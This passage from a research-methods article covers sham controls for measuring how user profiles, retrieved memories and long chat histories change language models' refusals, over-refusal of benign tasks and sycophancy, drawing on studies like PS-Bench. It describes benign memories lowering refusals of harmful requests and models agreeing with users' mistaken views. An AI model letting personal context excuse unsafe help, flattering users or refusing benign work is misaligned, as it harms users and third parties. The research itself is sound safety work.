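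In five of the six rows, the mental health sentence led to the highest refusal rate. Yildirim suggests that some of the effects may be specific to mental health, but the direct comparisons support this only weakly. The study compared the mental health sentence with each of the other two in three models and on two sets of tasks, and none of these 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in refusals. One showed a difference in task scores, with DeepSeek 3.2 scoring 3.7 points lower on benign tasks with the mental health sentence than with the one about a chronic condition. The appendix also left out Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the two models whose refusals of benign tasks rose most with the disclosure.

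Several conditions are still missing. Testing the wrapper on its own and around neutral text would help explain the context effect. Testing the disclosure without the rest of the biography would show whether it has the same effect when it is all the model knows about the user. Testing other generic biographies would show whether the project coordinator biography is unusual.

It would also be useful to run the tasks twice without a biography, because a model can refuse a task on one run and accept it on the next even if the prompt is identical. The repeat would show how many outcomes change by chance, which matters especially for a model as changeable as GPT 5.2.

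### Other refusal studies that come close

No published study of refusals appears to have compared a real profile with a sham profile that matches it in wrapper, length, tone and privacy, though several have used part of this design.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Before some requests, they put a short statement that the user was either a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. Both statements significantly raised refusals in three of the four models, even though they gave a professional reason for the request. The exception was Qwen 3, which refused only 21 of 1,000 requests without either statement. The supreme court statement had a similar effect on requests to extract information from real Swiss court judgments. Llama 3.1's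 refusal rate on the English versions rose from 18.8% to 69.0%.

Kucherenko and colleagues report that the exact phrasing made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't depend on one odd sentence. But they didn't test a statement about an unrelated job, such as "I am a pastry chef working for a national hotel chain", so part of the increase could come from opening a request with any formal self-introduction.

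*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) has the same gap for roles assigned to a model. It repeated classic psychology experiments with language models, including one in which participants divide rewards between arbitrary groups. Giving the model either of two personas sharply reduced refusals. The paper notes that the cause could be the personas' traits or simply having a persona, and suggests testing a persona with no traits, such as a bare name, to distinguish the two.

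*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), an older study, comes closer to a matched comparison. In it, the user claimed to support a team in the NFL, the main American football league. ChatGPT refused a Los Angeles Chargers fan more often than a Philadelphia Eagles fan, by 5% on requests for censored information, 7% on right-leaning political requests and 10% on left-leaning ones. Length and tone can hardly explain the gap, because such personas can differ in little more than the name of a team. But the study has no neutral profile to serve as the sham, as no team was obviously neutral. ChatGPT tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters more like declared conservatives, so even a favourite team can carry political information.

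Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a fuller set of controls to study sycophancy. Their full experiment had 13 conditions, which combined the different profiles with several kinds of earlier conversation. Researchers could use the same design to study refusals.

### What to report

A study that splits a change in refusals should state:

- **The prompts.** Readers need the exact text of every condition, including the wrapper, its position and the length in tokens. Yildirim printed both biographies in full, which is why it is possible to judge the control at all.
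- **The models and runs.** The report should name the version of each model, the settings, the dates, and how many times the model answered each request.
- **The counts.** For every model and condition, the report should give the number of requests and refusals, with harmful and harmless requests kept apart. Counts let readers use either scale and catch mistakes. For example, the text of Yildirim's paper gives GPT 5-mini's refusal rate on benign tasks without a biography as 11.4%, but the tables imply 1.1%.
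- **The changes for individual requests.** For each pair of conditions, readers need to know how many requests the model began to refuse and how many it stopped refusing. A net rise of 14 could mean 14 changes in one direction or 60 changes in both. Publishing the outcome of every request is better still.
- **All three effects, with intervals.** The context, content and total effects each need an uncertainty interval, whether or not they are significant. Yildirim gives intervals for harm scores but only p-values for refusals.
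- **The tests.** The report should say which comparisons the researchers planned in advance, how many the correction covered, and what size of effect they would have considered negligible.
- **The scoring.** Readers need to know who or what identified refusals, whether that judge could see the profile, and how often people agreed with it. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues relied on automatic detection without human checks and acknowledge that they may have missed some refusals.
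- **The mismatches.** No sham is perfect, so the report should list every known difference between the sham and the real profile besides the fact under study. In Yildirim's case, that list would include one extra sentence and its privacy.

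## Controls for memories retrieved by a chatbot

A biography or a set of custom instructions stays the same whatever the user asks, so the same placebo can replace it throughout a study. But a memory system usually stores short notes from past conversations, scores each one by its similarity to the new request, and adds the highest-scoring few to the prompt. A question about how to get into a locked car might retrieve notes about lost keys, while the same user's question about sleeping pills might retrieve notes about insomnia.

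A chatbot's memory system mainly selects notes that are relevant to the user's request. A placebo made of irrelevant notes can match the real ones in length and tone, but it lacks this relevance, so the right placebo depends on the claim being tested. A researcher needs irrelevant notes to show that a model refuses less because the notes concern the same subject as the request, and equally relevant notes about somebody else to show that it refuses less because the notes describe this particular user.

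### Where to get sham memories

Suppose a system retrieves three notes from a store of 200. The table gives invented refusal rates for requests about locked cars, with an example note for each condition.

| Notes in the prompt | Example | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (wrapper only) | – | 40% |
| The user's three lowest-ranked notes | "User is learning Portuguese" | 38% |
| Three random notes from the user's store | "User's brother owns an old van" | 36% |
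| The three best matches from another user's store | "User locked her keys in a rental car" | 23% |
| The user's own three best matches | "User lost the only key to his hatchback" | 20% |

Random notes come from the same person and have the same format, so the 16-point gap between them and the user's best-matching notes measures what selection by relevance adds. The other 4 points come from having any notes from this user. A random draw will sometimes pick a relevant note, especially if the user talks about cars all the time, which makes the gap look too small. Several draws per request would at least show how much the result varies by chance.

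The lowest-ranked notes are less likely to be relevant, but they may be unusual in other ways. A fragment such as "User said thanks" may score badly against almost every request and so appear in hundreds of prompts. It is safer to discard fragments and draw notes at random from the bottom half of the ranking, matching their length to that of the retrieved notes.

One control retrieves the notes that best match the request from another user's store, so the notes cover the same subject but describe a different person. Since the model can't tell whose notes they are, the 3-point gap must come from what the notes say. The other user's notes may fit the request less well, so the researcher should report the similarity scores of both sets. Pairing every store with every set of requests, as with whole profiles, evens out differences between the users.

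Whether a retrieved history is relevant can matter more than whether it belongs to the user. In the news-sorting experiment by Romanova and colleagues, a user's own history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when it included an article from the same category as the one to be sorted, and lowered it by 0.7 points when it didn't. When only a similar user's history included the right category, using that history gave results 4.6 points better than using the user's own. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which retrieving relevant items from other people's profiles helped on two tasks and hurt on four.

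Romanova and colleagues also replaced the six articles in a history one at a time. Replacing one or two changed accuracy by at most about half a point, even when the new articles came from a random user, while replacing all six lowered it by 10.1 points. A sham that replaces only one of three notes could therefore miss most of the effect. However, their system compressed the history before passing it to the language model and may have been unusually insensitive to small changes.

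Raters can check the sham notes with a scale from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026). It sorts memories by whether the user would almost never recall them when making the request ("ignore"), might recall them ("support") or would inevitably recall them ("dominate"). For a food order, a liking for Sichuan food falls under "support" and being vegetarian falls under "dominate". The same liking falls under "ignore" for a question about the weather. Random and low-ranked shams should mostly fall under "ignore", and another user's best matches should have about the same mix of categories as the real notes. For a refusal study, raters also need to judge whether a note would make the request look more justified, since a user might recall a note that has no such effect.

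The rules for matching length and tone are the same as for any sham profile, but retrieved notes need some extra care:

- Sham notes need the same dates, tags and keywords as real ones. Some systems add a line of context and several keywords to every note.
- The store must not change during the test. If the system saves a permissive answer and retrieves it for the next request, the requests are no longer independent.
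- Some systems may retrieve nothing when no note is relevant. A sham then creates a prompt that the product would never send, so the researcher should analyse those requests separately.

### PS-Bench and intent legitimation

No study in this area seems to have used all of these controls. PS-Bench, a careful benchmark built by Guo and colleagues, uses a simpler baseline. It gives a chatbot the conversation histories of ten invented users, who talk about routines, hobbies, work and plans. It then sends the chatbot 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including hate speech, self-harm, financial crime and privacy leakage.

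Guo and colleagues combined five models with five memory systems, each of which retrieved three memories per request. The baseline, a wrapper-only condition, used the same template with no memories. The table shows the average attack success rate for each model, with the memory systems that produced the smallest and largest rates.

| Model | No memories | Lowest rate with memories | Highest rate with memories |
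|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations. Guo and colleagues report increases of 15.8% to 243.7% of the baseline, which is 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. All five models predate 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

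The paper's explanation is intent legitimation, in which harmless memories lead the model to infer a harmless purpose, so a request it would otherwise refuse looks justified. In the paper's example, a model without memories refuses a malicious request, but a model with memories of hikes by Audrey, one of the invented users, treats it as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. Intent legitimation differs from most known ways of getting around a refusal because nobody planted the memories to deceive the model.

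Guo and colleagues looked for the same process inside Qwen3-8B by comparing its internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on known malicious and known harmless prompts. Adding memories moved the activity on harmful requests towards the activity on harmless prompts, as intent legitimation predicts. But any friendly, everyday text might do the same, and the comparison had no sham memories to rule this out.

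In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how to alter a pottery kiln so that it can melt identifying marks off metal. The model refuses without memories but treats the request as a creative project when it has them. The retrieved memories, as the paper summarizes them, are about hiking, cycling and camping, which give little reason to melt metal. The change may therefore have come from the prompt describing a pleasant, ordinary person.

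### Subject or amount

The best evidence that the content of memories has an effect comes from themed histories. Guo and colleagues wrote extra conversations about irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness, and added them to the histories of two users per theme. Attack success rose mainly when the theme matched the category of the request. Because the systems still retrieved three memories each time, the number of memories can't explain why one theme had more effect than another on the same category.

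The comparison has two weaknesses. Each theme had its own pair of users, chosen because the theme suited them, so differences between themes partly reflect differences between users. The increases are also relative to the baseline without memories, but the same users' ordinary memories would have been a closer control.

The paper describes attack success as stable or lower when the theme of the history did not match the category of the request, but its averages make this unlikely to hold in general. For GPT-4o with LDAgent, the average attack success rate across the themed histories was at least 10 points above the baseline in all eight categories. On medical requests, it rose from 8.0% to 18.6%. If only one of the five themes had caused that rise, it would have had to raise the rate by about 53 points. Memories on other subjects probably raised the rate too, and part of that increase could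 be a context effect.

The number of memories also made a difference. The table shows the average attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini.

| Memories retrieved | LDAgent | MemOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 31.2% | 31.9% |

Every extra memory adds both text and facts, so the table can't show which matters. The first few memories had more effect per memory than the last five. This could be because lower-ranked memories are less relevant to the request, or because the effect of added text levels off.

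The results by category give some evidence that the memories' content matters, not just their length. Going from one MemOS memory to ten raised attack success on self-harm requests from 16.9% to 28.5%, but slightly lowered it on abuse requests, from 49.5% to 47.1%. If only length mattered, both rates would probably have moved in the same direction. Length might still affect the two categories differently, however, because the model already answered about half of the abuse requests.

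A better test would put ten notes in every prompt, vary how many are best matches, and fill the rest with random notes of the same length. If attack success rose with the number of best matches, length could not be the reason. A second test could measure the effect of length by keeping three best matches and adding increasing numbers of random notes.

Explicit user profiles also need a placebo control. When Guo and colleagues added a description of the user's personality to the retrieved memories, the rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 28.1% to 33.6% with LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% with MemOS. A sham description of equal length would show how much of the increase comes from the personality information.

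Some requests for private information in PS-Bench are for the user's own address or phone number, which a model can reveal only if it is in the memory store. Adding such details raised GPT-4o's attack success rate in this category from 7.4% to 26.8% with A-mem. A sham without these details would lower the rate just by making the correct answer unavailable, so an average meant to measure willingness to help should exclude requests for private information.

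### A bland history is not a neutral one

A user with a dull history might serve as a control without the need to write shams. Evan, a user in PS-Bench, is a good candidate because he mostly talks about routine daily activities. Guo and colleagues tested models with his history on a harder set of requests, which another language model had written to fit each user's life. The table gives Evan's attack success rates.

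| Model | No memories | A-mem | MemOS | LDAgent | Average with memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% | 11.5% | 13.9% |

The percentages imply 182 requests. On GPT-4o-mini, Evan's memories changed the total by only one or two requests, so a researcher who tested only this model might have used his history as a placebo. On Qwen3-235B, the same history doubled the rate. Audrey was less affected than Evan on that model, as her average rose by 5.5 points and his by 7.3.

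The requests deliberately drew on Evan's life, so even ordinary facts about his day could have been relevant. These results therefore don't show that dull text makes Qwen3-235B more compliant. Testing his memories on requests written for the other nine users would help to separate the effect of dull text from the effect of relevance. Until then, his history can't serve as a sham for requests built around it.

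### Evidence from web pages

Studies of web search have reached opposite conclusions about whether the relevance of retrieved content matters. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal rates fell when five models were given access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, access to Wikipedia lowered Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate from 96% to 68% and GPT-4o-mini's from 96% to 85%. Because the depth and accuracy of the search made little difference, the paper suggests that "the mere presence of retrieved content" changes behaviour.

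The search systems looked for material related to the request, so this comparison did not include a control with irrelevant text of equal length. The search software also added tools and instructions that the baseline lacked.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, controlled the retrieved text more closely by fixing the web page for each harmful request. Even pages that warned against the harmful act made answers an average of 25% more harmful than the baseline without a page. The effect was strongest when the page was about the subject of the request, and the researchers conclude that relevance triggers it.

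This suggests that the effect comes from the content of the retrieved text rather than its mere presence. But the result may not carry over to personal memories, because a web page about the harmful act is much more directly useful than a memory of a hike.

Nawal and colleagues also found that models complied more, on average, when they fetched the page with a tool than when the same text was already in the prompt. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers averaged 2.66 with the tool and 2.47 without it. Only five of the eight models showed a difference in this direction, and the two prompts were also worded differently. If a chatbot fetches old conversations through a tool call, as Claude does, sham memories should arrive through a tool call too.

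### A placebo for the safety reminder

Guo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Before the model answers, the system uses a second prompt to look for memories that might make the request seem justified. If it finds any, it writes a short reminder not to let personal information excuse an unsafe request, and adds it to the model's prompt. The table shows the effect on GPT-4o-mini, whose attack success rate without memories was 23.1%.

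| Memory system | With memories | With memories and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% |
| A-mem | 29.7% | 24.1% |

The paper takes this recovery as evidence that intent legitimation is a major cause of the problem. But a reminder that only cancelled the effect of the memories should have brought the rate back to about 23.1%. With MemOS and MemU, the rate fell more than 3 points below that, so the reminder must also have prevented harmful answers that the model would have given without memories.

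The overshoot is much larger on the requests written to fit each user. Averaged over the ten users, attack success was 28.4% without memories, 35.4% with A-mem and 15.5% with A-mem and the reminder. The reminder removed about 20 points, although the memories had added only about 7. For Evan, the memories added only one harmful answer, raising the count from 36 to 37, but the reminder cut it to 19.

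The reminder's wording probably explains much of this. The prompt used to generate it includes an instruction to state that "safety takes precedence over personalization" and lists many kinds of content that call for a refusal, including illegal acts, unethical conduct and expressions of distress. Such a reminder would make many models more cautious with or without information about the user.

To separate repair from general caution, a researcher can run the reminder with and without memories:

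Repair = (drop caused by the reminder with memories) − (drop caused by the reminder without memories)

With memories from MemOS, the reminder lowers the rate by 9.1 points. If it also lowered the rate by 6 points without memories, only 3.1 points would count as repair. Guo and colleagues don't report the drop without memories.

Placebo reminders can further separate the possible causes of the effect. One placebo would match the real reminder's length but ask the model to read everything carefully and reply in a natural tone, which would show the effect of adding an instruction. Another would tell the model to refuse harmful requests but not mention memories, which would show the effect of a general safety warning. The real reminder would have to work better than both placebos before its advice about personal information could be credited.

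Researchers should also test each version on harmless requests to measure over-refusal. Guo and colleagues tested whether the system could still answer questions about past conversations. Its scores hardly changed with MemOS or MemU but fell clearly with A-mem. These scores measure recall, so they don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

The study by Yu and colleagues has a similar gap, because it tested its safety prompts only on models with search. With Wikipedia as the search source, the prompts raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on the same harmful requests from 68% to 84%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 85% to 76%. That drop may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that safety prompts always have the intended effect.

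### The same memories in different wrappers

The heading above a list of memories can matter nearly as much as their content. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy rather than refusals. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view about science or morality and the assistant corrected it. They then asked a related question with a correct answer. They measured the share of questions that a model answers correctly without context but gets wrong, in a way that favors the user's view, when the prompt includes the old conversation or memories of it.

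GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on moral questions was 5.7% with the full conversation and 41.2% with memories from Mem0. The researchers varied the text and the wrapper separately to find the cause. The table shows sycophancy on moral questions.

| Text in the prompt | Memory wrapper | Minimal wrapper | Chat wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted memories | 31.2% | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| Original conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% | – |

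Changing the wrapper around the same memories changed the rate by 11.2 points. The memory wrapper was only the heading "Available memories:" above a bulleted list. Keeping this wrapper but replacing the memories with the original conversation lowered the rate by 9.8 points, so changing the wrapper had about as much effect as changing the text.

The wrapper's effect also depends on the text inside it. Moving from the minimal wrapper to the memory wrapper added 3.5 points for the extracted memories and 8.8 for the conversation. A wrapper effect measured around neutral text may not hold for real memories, so a sham should use the real wrapper throughout. If a study presented real memories as a bulleted list and sham memories as earlier chat turns, it could find a large content effect that was mostly due to the layout.

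Bensal and colleagues mainly blame sycophancy on the step that turns a conversation into memories, which tends to keep the user's opinion and lose the assistant's correction. The length of the memories is unlikely to explain it. On moral questions, Mem0 caused the most sycophancy in GPT-5.2 even though it added only 47 tokens on average. MemOS added 143 tokens and led to 34.3% sycophancy, and Zep added 79 and led to 18.1%. When the researchers replaced the memories with summaries of different lengths, sycophancy did not consistently rise or fall with length.

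They also tested a disclaimer, which warned that the memories might contain opinions or misconceptions and were not evidence for any answer. With Mem0, it lowered sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5% and raised accuracy from 56.0% to 69.5%. General caution is a less plausible explanation for this result than for the drop in PS-Bench, because a model can't become more accurate just by refusing. The disclaimer still needs a placebo, since any extra sentences between the memories and the question might weaken the memories' influence. A suitable placebo would have the same length and position but say only that the memories come from an earlier conversation and are in no particular order.

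## Controls for long conversation histories

When a user keeps one chat open for weeks, the model receives the whole conversation with each new request. This history includes the model's own replies and can run to tens of thousands of tokens, much more than a profile or a few retrieved notes. The placebo is a sham history, a conversation of the same length and form that is irrelevant to the request.

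The best-controlled studies of long histories measure sycophancy or success at a task, not refusals. Researchers can use the same methods to study refusals, and should expect that a long history can change a model's behaviour even if it contains nothing about the user. The size and direction of the change may be different for refusals, since the effect can differ even between two kinds of sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that real chat histories made three of five models more likely to tell users they had done nothing wrong. In the two models tested on political questions, the same histories had no significant overall effect on how closely the answers matched the users' views. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies became less common as hostile conversations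 went on, but does not establish that the accumulated text was the only cause.

### Three kinds of sham history

Suppose a door fitter has used one chat for two weeks. The conversation covers lock cylinders, a quarrel with a brother and a spreadsheet for invoices. The AI refused one request, when the fitter asked how to open a neighbour's door without a key. The fitter now asks how burglars open a locked patio door.

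A researcher can replace this history with unrelated dialogues from a public collection, joined end to end until they reach the same number of tokens, or with a different user's history with the same chatbot, cut to the same length. The third option is to keep the door fitter's messages and replace each of the model's replies with a neutral word such as "Acknowledged".

| Feature of the real history | Unrelated dialogues | Another user's history | Neutralized replies |
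|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | Kept | Kept, after trimming | Kept only if the neutral replies are padded |
| Number and length of turns | Usually different | Similar | Number kept |
| Topics | Lost | Another user's | Kept in the user's messages |
| User's facts and writing style | Lost | Another user's | Kept |
| Style of the model's replies | Usually another model's | Kept, if the same model wrote them | Lost |
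| Earlier refusals | Usually none | Another user's | Lost, but the refused requests remain |

The first two controls remove the facts about the user, so they can replace the sham profile when calculating a content effect. The neutralized history keeps those facts and tests whether the change comes from the model's earlier replies, since a model that has already explained lock cylinders in detail may keep answering in the same way.

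A researcher who builds a sham history by joining unrelated dialogues should leave out any that concern the subject of the test request, contain personal details or end with an unfinished task. The sham should match the real history in number of turns as well as tokens, because forty short exchanges may affect a model differently from ten long ones. It should also end with a reply from the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built this into their software because some models' formatting could otherwise merge the test request with the user message before it.

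Earlier refusals matter more here than in a study of sycophancy. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studied conversations where users clarify what they want and reports that the model's first response strongly affected how useful the whole conversation was. But the conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether or not that first response was safe, so an early refusal doesn't guarantee later ones.

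If the door fitter's history contains a refusal and the sham contains none, the content effect will include any tendency of the model to refuse again because it refused earlier. The researcher can add a refusal of an unrelated request at the same point in the sham. Comparing the real history with a version in which only the refusal is neutralized would show how much that reply contributes.

### Real histories against unrelated dialogues

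Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had a single continuous conversation with it. The students sent 90 messages on average, and their histories averaged 34,416 tokens, ranging from 4,379 to 116,129.

The researchers then placed each history before ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts by Reddit users whom other users judged to have behaved badly. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault on the user's part. A language model scored the answers and agreed with the majority of human raters on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

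The researchers made each sham history by joining random dialogues from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT, to match the length of a student's real history. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without any context, then the change in percentage points with each kind of history. The last column is the real history's change minus the sham's, which corresponds to the content effect.

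| Model | No context | Unrelated dialogues | Real history | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +2.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | −0.8 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 | +13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | +9.5 |

In GPT 4.1 Mini, dialogues unrelated to the user raised sycophancy as much as the user's own history did. They accounted for most of the rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro and about three-fifths of it in Llama 4 Scout.

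GPT 5.1 is the opposite case. Its change with real histories was not statistically significant, so a study without a sham would have found no sign that they affected it. But unrelated dialogues of the same length made it significantly less agreeable, and subtracting that change from the change with real histories leaves the largest remainder of the five models. The effect of adding a long dialogue and the effect of the real histories' content seem to have partly cancelled.

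These remainders are rough. Jain and colleagues did not test the difference between real and sham histories. For Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remainder is no larger than the standard error of the real-history estimate alone, so it could easily be due to chance.

The two columns also come from separate regressions with different terms. The regressions for real histories let the effect vary with the user's gender and politics and, for two of the AI models, with how well the model understood the user's personality. The published figures for real histories therefore don't describe the average user. For GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they describe users who were neither men nor liberals.

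Weighting the coefficients by the make-up of the sample gives average increases of 1.9 points for GPT 5.1 and 10.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remainders are then 10.7 and 0.8 points, so nearly all of Gemini's increase would have occurred with unrelated text. The researchers also ran a single regression with every kind of context, which gives remainders of 4.0, 0.5, 10.7, 3.1 and 7.8 points, in the order of the table. Its coefficients apply to a similar subgroup of users, but the ranking of the models is the same.

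Llama 4 Scout's result is the least reliable. The model produced gibberish with some histories, and the researchers excluded these, leaving 17 of the 38 sham histories and 23 of the real ones. The remaining sham and real histories may differ in length or in other ways. A fairer comparison would use only the students for whom the model gave coherent responses with both histories.

The user was not the only difference between the sham and real histories. UltraChat conversations have fewer than four turns each and mostly concern facts and writing tasks, while the students also asked about stress, money and relationships. The replies in the real histories came from GPT 4.1 Mini, which was the most agreeable of the five models when tested without context. The other models may have imitated some of its manner, so part of the remainder may reflect which model wrote the replies. A neutralized version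 of each history would help separate the effect of the replies from the effect of the user.

A third condition replaced the history with a memory profile, a summary of the user's personality in at most 20 sentences. Sycophancy rose by 45 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini, far more than with the full histories. But the profile was much shorter than the history and came with an instruction to respond based on the user's personality traits. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may influence sycophancy more than the context itself.

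The unrelated dialogues can't serve as the placebo for this condition because they match neither its length nor its wrapper. A better placebo would put another student's memory profile in the same prompt. If sycophancy rose nearly as much with the wrong student's profile, the likelier cause would be the instruction or the presence of any personal description.

### Technical conversations and other people's conversations

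The study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested several kinds of 32,000-token conversation without a profile. One was the unrelated technical conversation described earlier, and the others came from a public collection of invented personas and their chat histories. The table shows how each conversation changed inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone, averaged over 14 models.

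| Conversation before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Technical | −1.45 |
| The persona's own | +1.7 |
| A very different persona's | +2.2 |
| Mixed, about 10% personal | +2.4 |
| Mixed, about 50% personal | +2.6 |

The content effect changes sign depending on which sham history is used. The persona's own history raised inappropriate agreement by 3.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 3.5) compared with the technical conversation, but lowered it by 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) compared with the other persona's history. The researchers had picked the other persona to differ as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race, so a chance similarity between the two personas is unlikely to explain the result. Any personal conversation seems to make these models more agreeable, even if it isn't the user's own.

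If a model refuses less after a user's real history than after a series of coding questions, the reason may be that the history is chatty and personal, rather than any facts about the user. To claim that those facts matter, a researcher also needs to test the model with another user's history as a sham control.

Mixed conversations with about 10% personal text had as much effect as wholly personal ones, so a few personal exchanges left in a set of unrelated dialogues could make the set unsuitable as a placebo. Searching for names and facts about the user wouldn't find all of these exchanges, because another person's small talk may be enough to produce the effect.

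The technical conversation had as many tokens as the personas' histories but only 89 messages, while the histories averaged 226. The 3.2-point difference may therefore partly reflect the histories' shorter, more frequent turns. Every test message also followed the same technical conversation, so any peculiarity in it would have affected the whole comparison. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing new dialogues for each student.

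Long unrelated text lowered agreement slightly in this study and raised it in three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested. The two studies used different text, tasks and definitions of sycophancy, and mostly different models, so a researcher can't assume that the context effect from either one will hold in a new experiment.

### Neutralizing the model's replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the third kind of sham in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They used conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task, such as a mathematics problem or a database query, one piece at a time. Models tend to do worse on these than when they get the whole task at once, and Li and colleagues asked whether the models' own earlier replies partly caused this.

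Researchers took completed conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models and six types of task, the average score rose by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1).

Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the conversation, which could itself improve the score. In a second version, the researchers therefore repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply had its original number of words. They compared the two versions on 264 conversations:

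| Replacement for earlier replies | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Acknowledged" once | +6.9 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| "Acknowledged" repeated to the original length | +6.8 | 2.7 to 11.0 |

Restoring the length changed the score by −0.1 points (−3.9 to 3.5), so the shorter history probably doesn't explain more than half of the gain, although the interval is wide enough that it could. The repeated word also makes the conversation very strange, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this control tests only surface length. They measured that length in words rather than in each model's tokens.

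The average effect was small because large effects in opposite directions partly offset each other. Neutralizing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that required the model to call functions and lowered them by 13.3 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of code were useful. On pass/fail tasks, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. A refusal study could show a similar pattern if earlier replies made the model more likely to help with some requests and less likely to help with others.

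Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements made no difference. Some of these improvements may be due to chance. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, only 43 had the same type of effect every time. Rerunning the original conversations unedited would show how many improve without a replacement.

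This method suits earlier refusals well, because the researcher can neutralize one refusal and leave everything else unchanged. But the user's next message may then make little sense, for example if it complains about the removed refusal. Li and colleagues' results likewise don't cover how a user would have reacted to different replies. Researchers studying refusals should check the user message that follows each edited reply and, if it depends on the missing text, neutralize that message in the comparison condition too.

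### Why distance must match as well as length

Two prompts of the same length can place the profile at different distances from the request. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the effect of a matched profile fell from about 7 points to 3.9 when a technical conversation came between the profile and the message.

The distance between the profile and the request may explain much of this fall, but the kind of text between them also matters. A different persona's conversation was about as long as the technical one but reduced the profile's effect further, to 2.8 points. The persona's own conversation reduced it to 1.8, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the information in the profile. A sham history placed between a profile and a request should therefore be the same kind of text as the real history.

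The experiment also changed total length and distance together, because the profile always came first. To separate them, a researcher can put the same filler text before the profile in one condition and after it in another. The refusal rates in this example are invented:

| Order of the text | Real profile | Sham profile | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, request | 20% | 35% | −15 points |
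| Filler, profile, request | 22% | 36% | −14 |
| Profile, filler, request | 31% | 38% | −7 |

The last two rows have the same total length and the same distance between the system prompt and the request. Length weakens the content effect by 1 point, and distance between the profile and the request weakens it by another 7. If the researcher compared a real profile after the filler with a sham profile before it, the apparent effect would be −16 points, even though the prompts were equally long. The profile should be in a user message in all three rows, because moving it between the system prompt and a user message would change its role as well as its position.

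Distance from the final request may matter less for some outcomes. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.005) between that distance and the effect of replacing a reply. But their conversations had only about six earlier replies on average, and the tasks required the model to use information from the whole conversation, so the result is weak evidence about a profile 32,000 tokens away.

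The same problem arises within a history. If the door fitter discussed lock cylinders just before asking about patio doors, the text that replaces this exchange should also come just before the request. Researchers can ensure this by replacing only the relevant exchanges, each with an unrelated one of the same length and number of turns, and keeping the rest word for word. This preserves nearly all of the user's style and leaves every other message at its original distance from the request.

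Finding every relevant exchange in a history of 34,000 tokens is difficult, since even a passing remark about work could identify a door fitter. The researcher should therefore also test another user's complete history. If the refusal rate with the edited history is close to the rate with the original but far from the rate with the other user's, the edited history may still contain something relevant.
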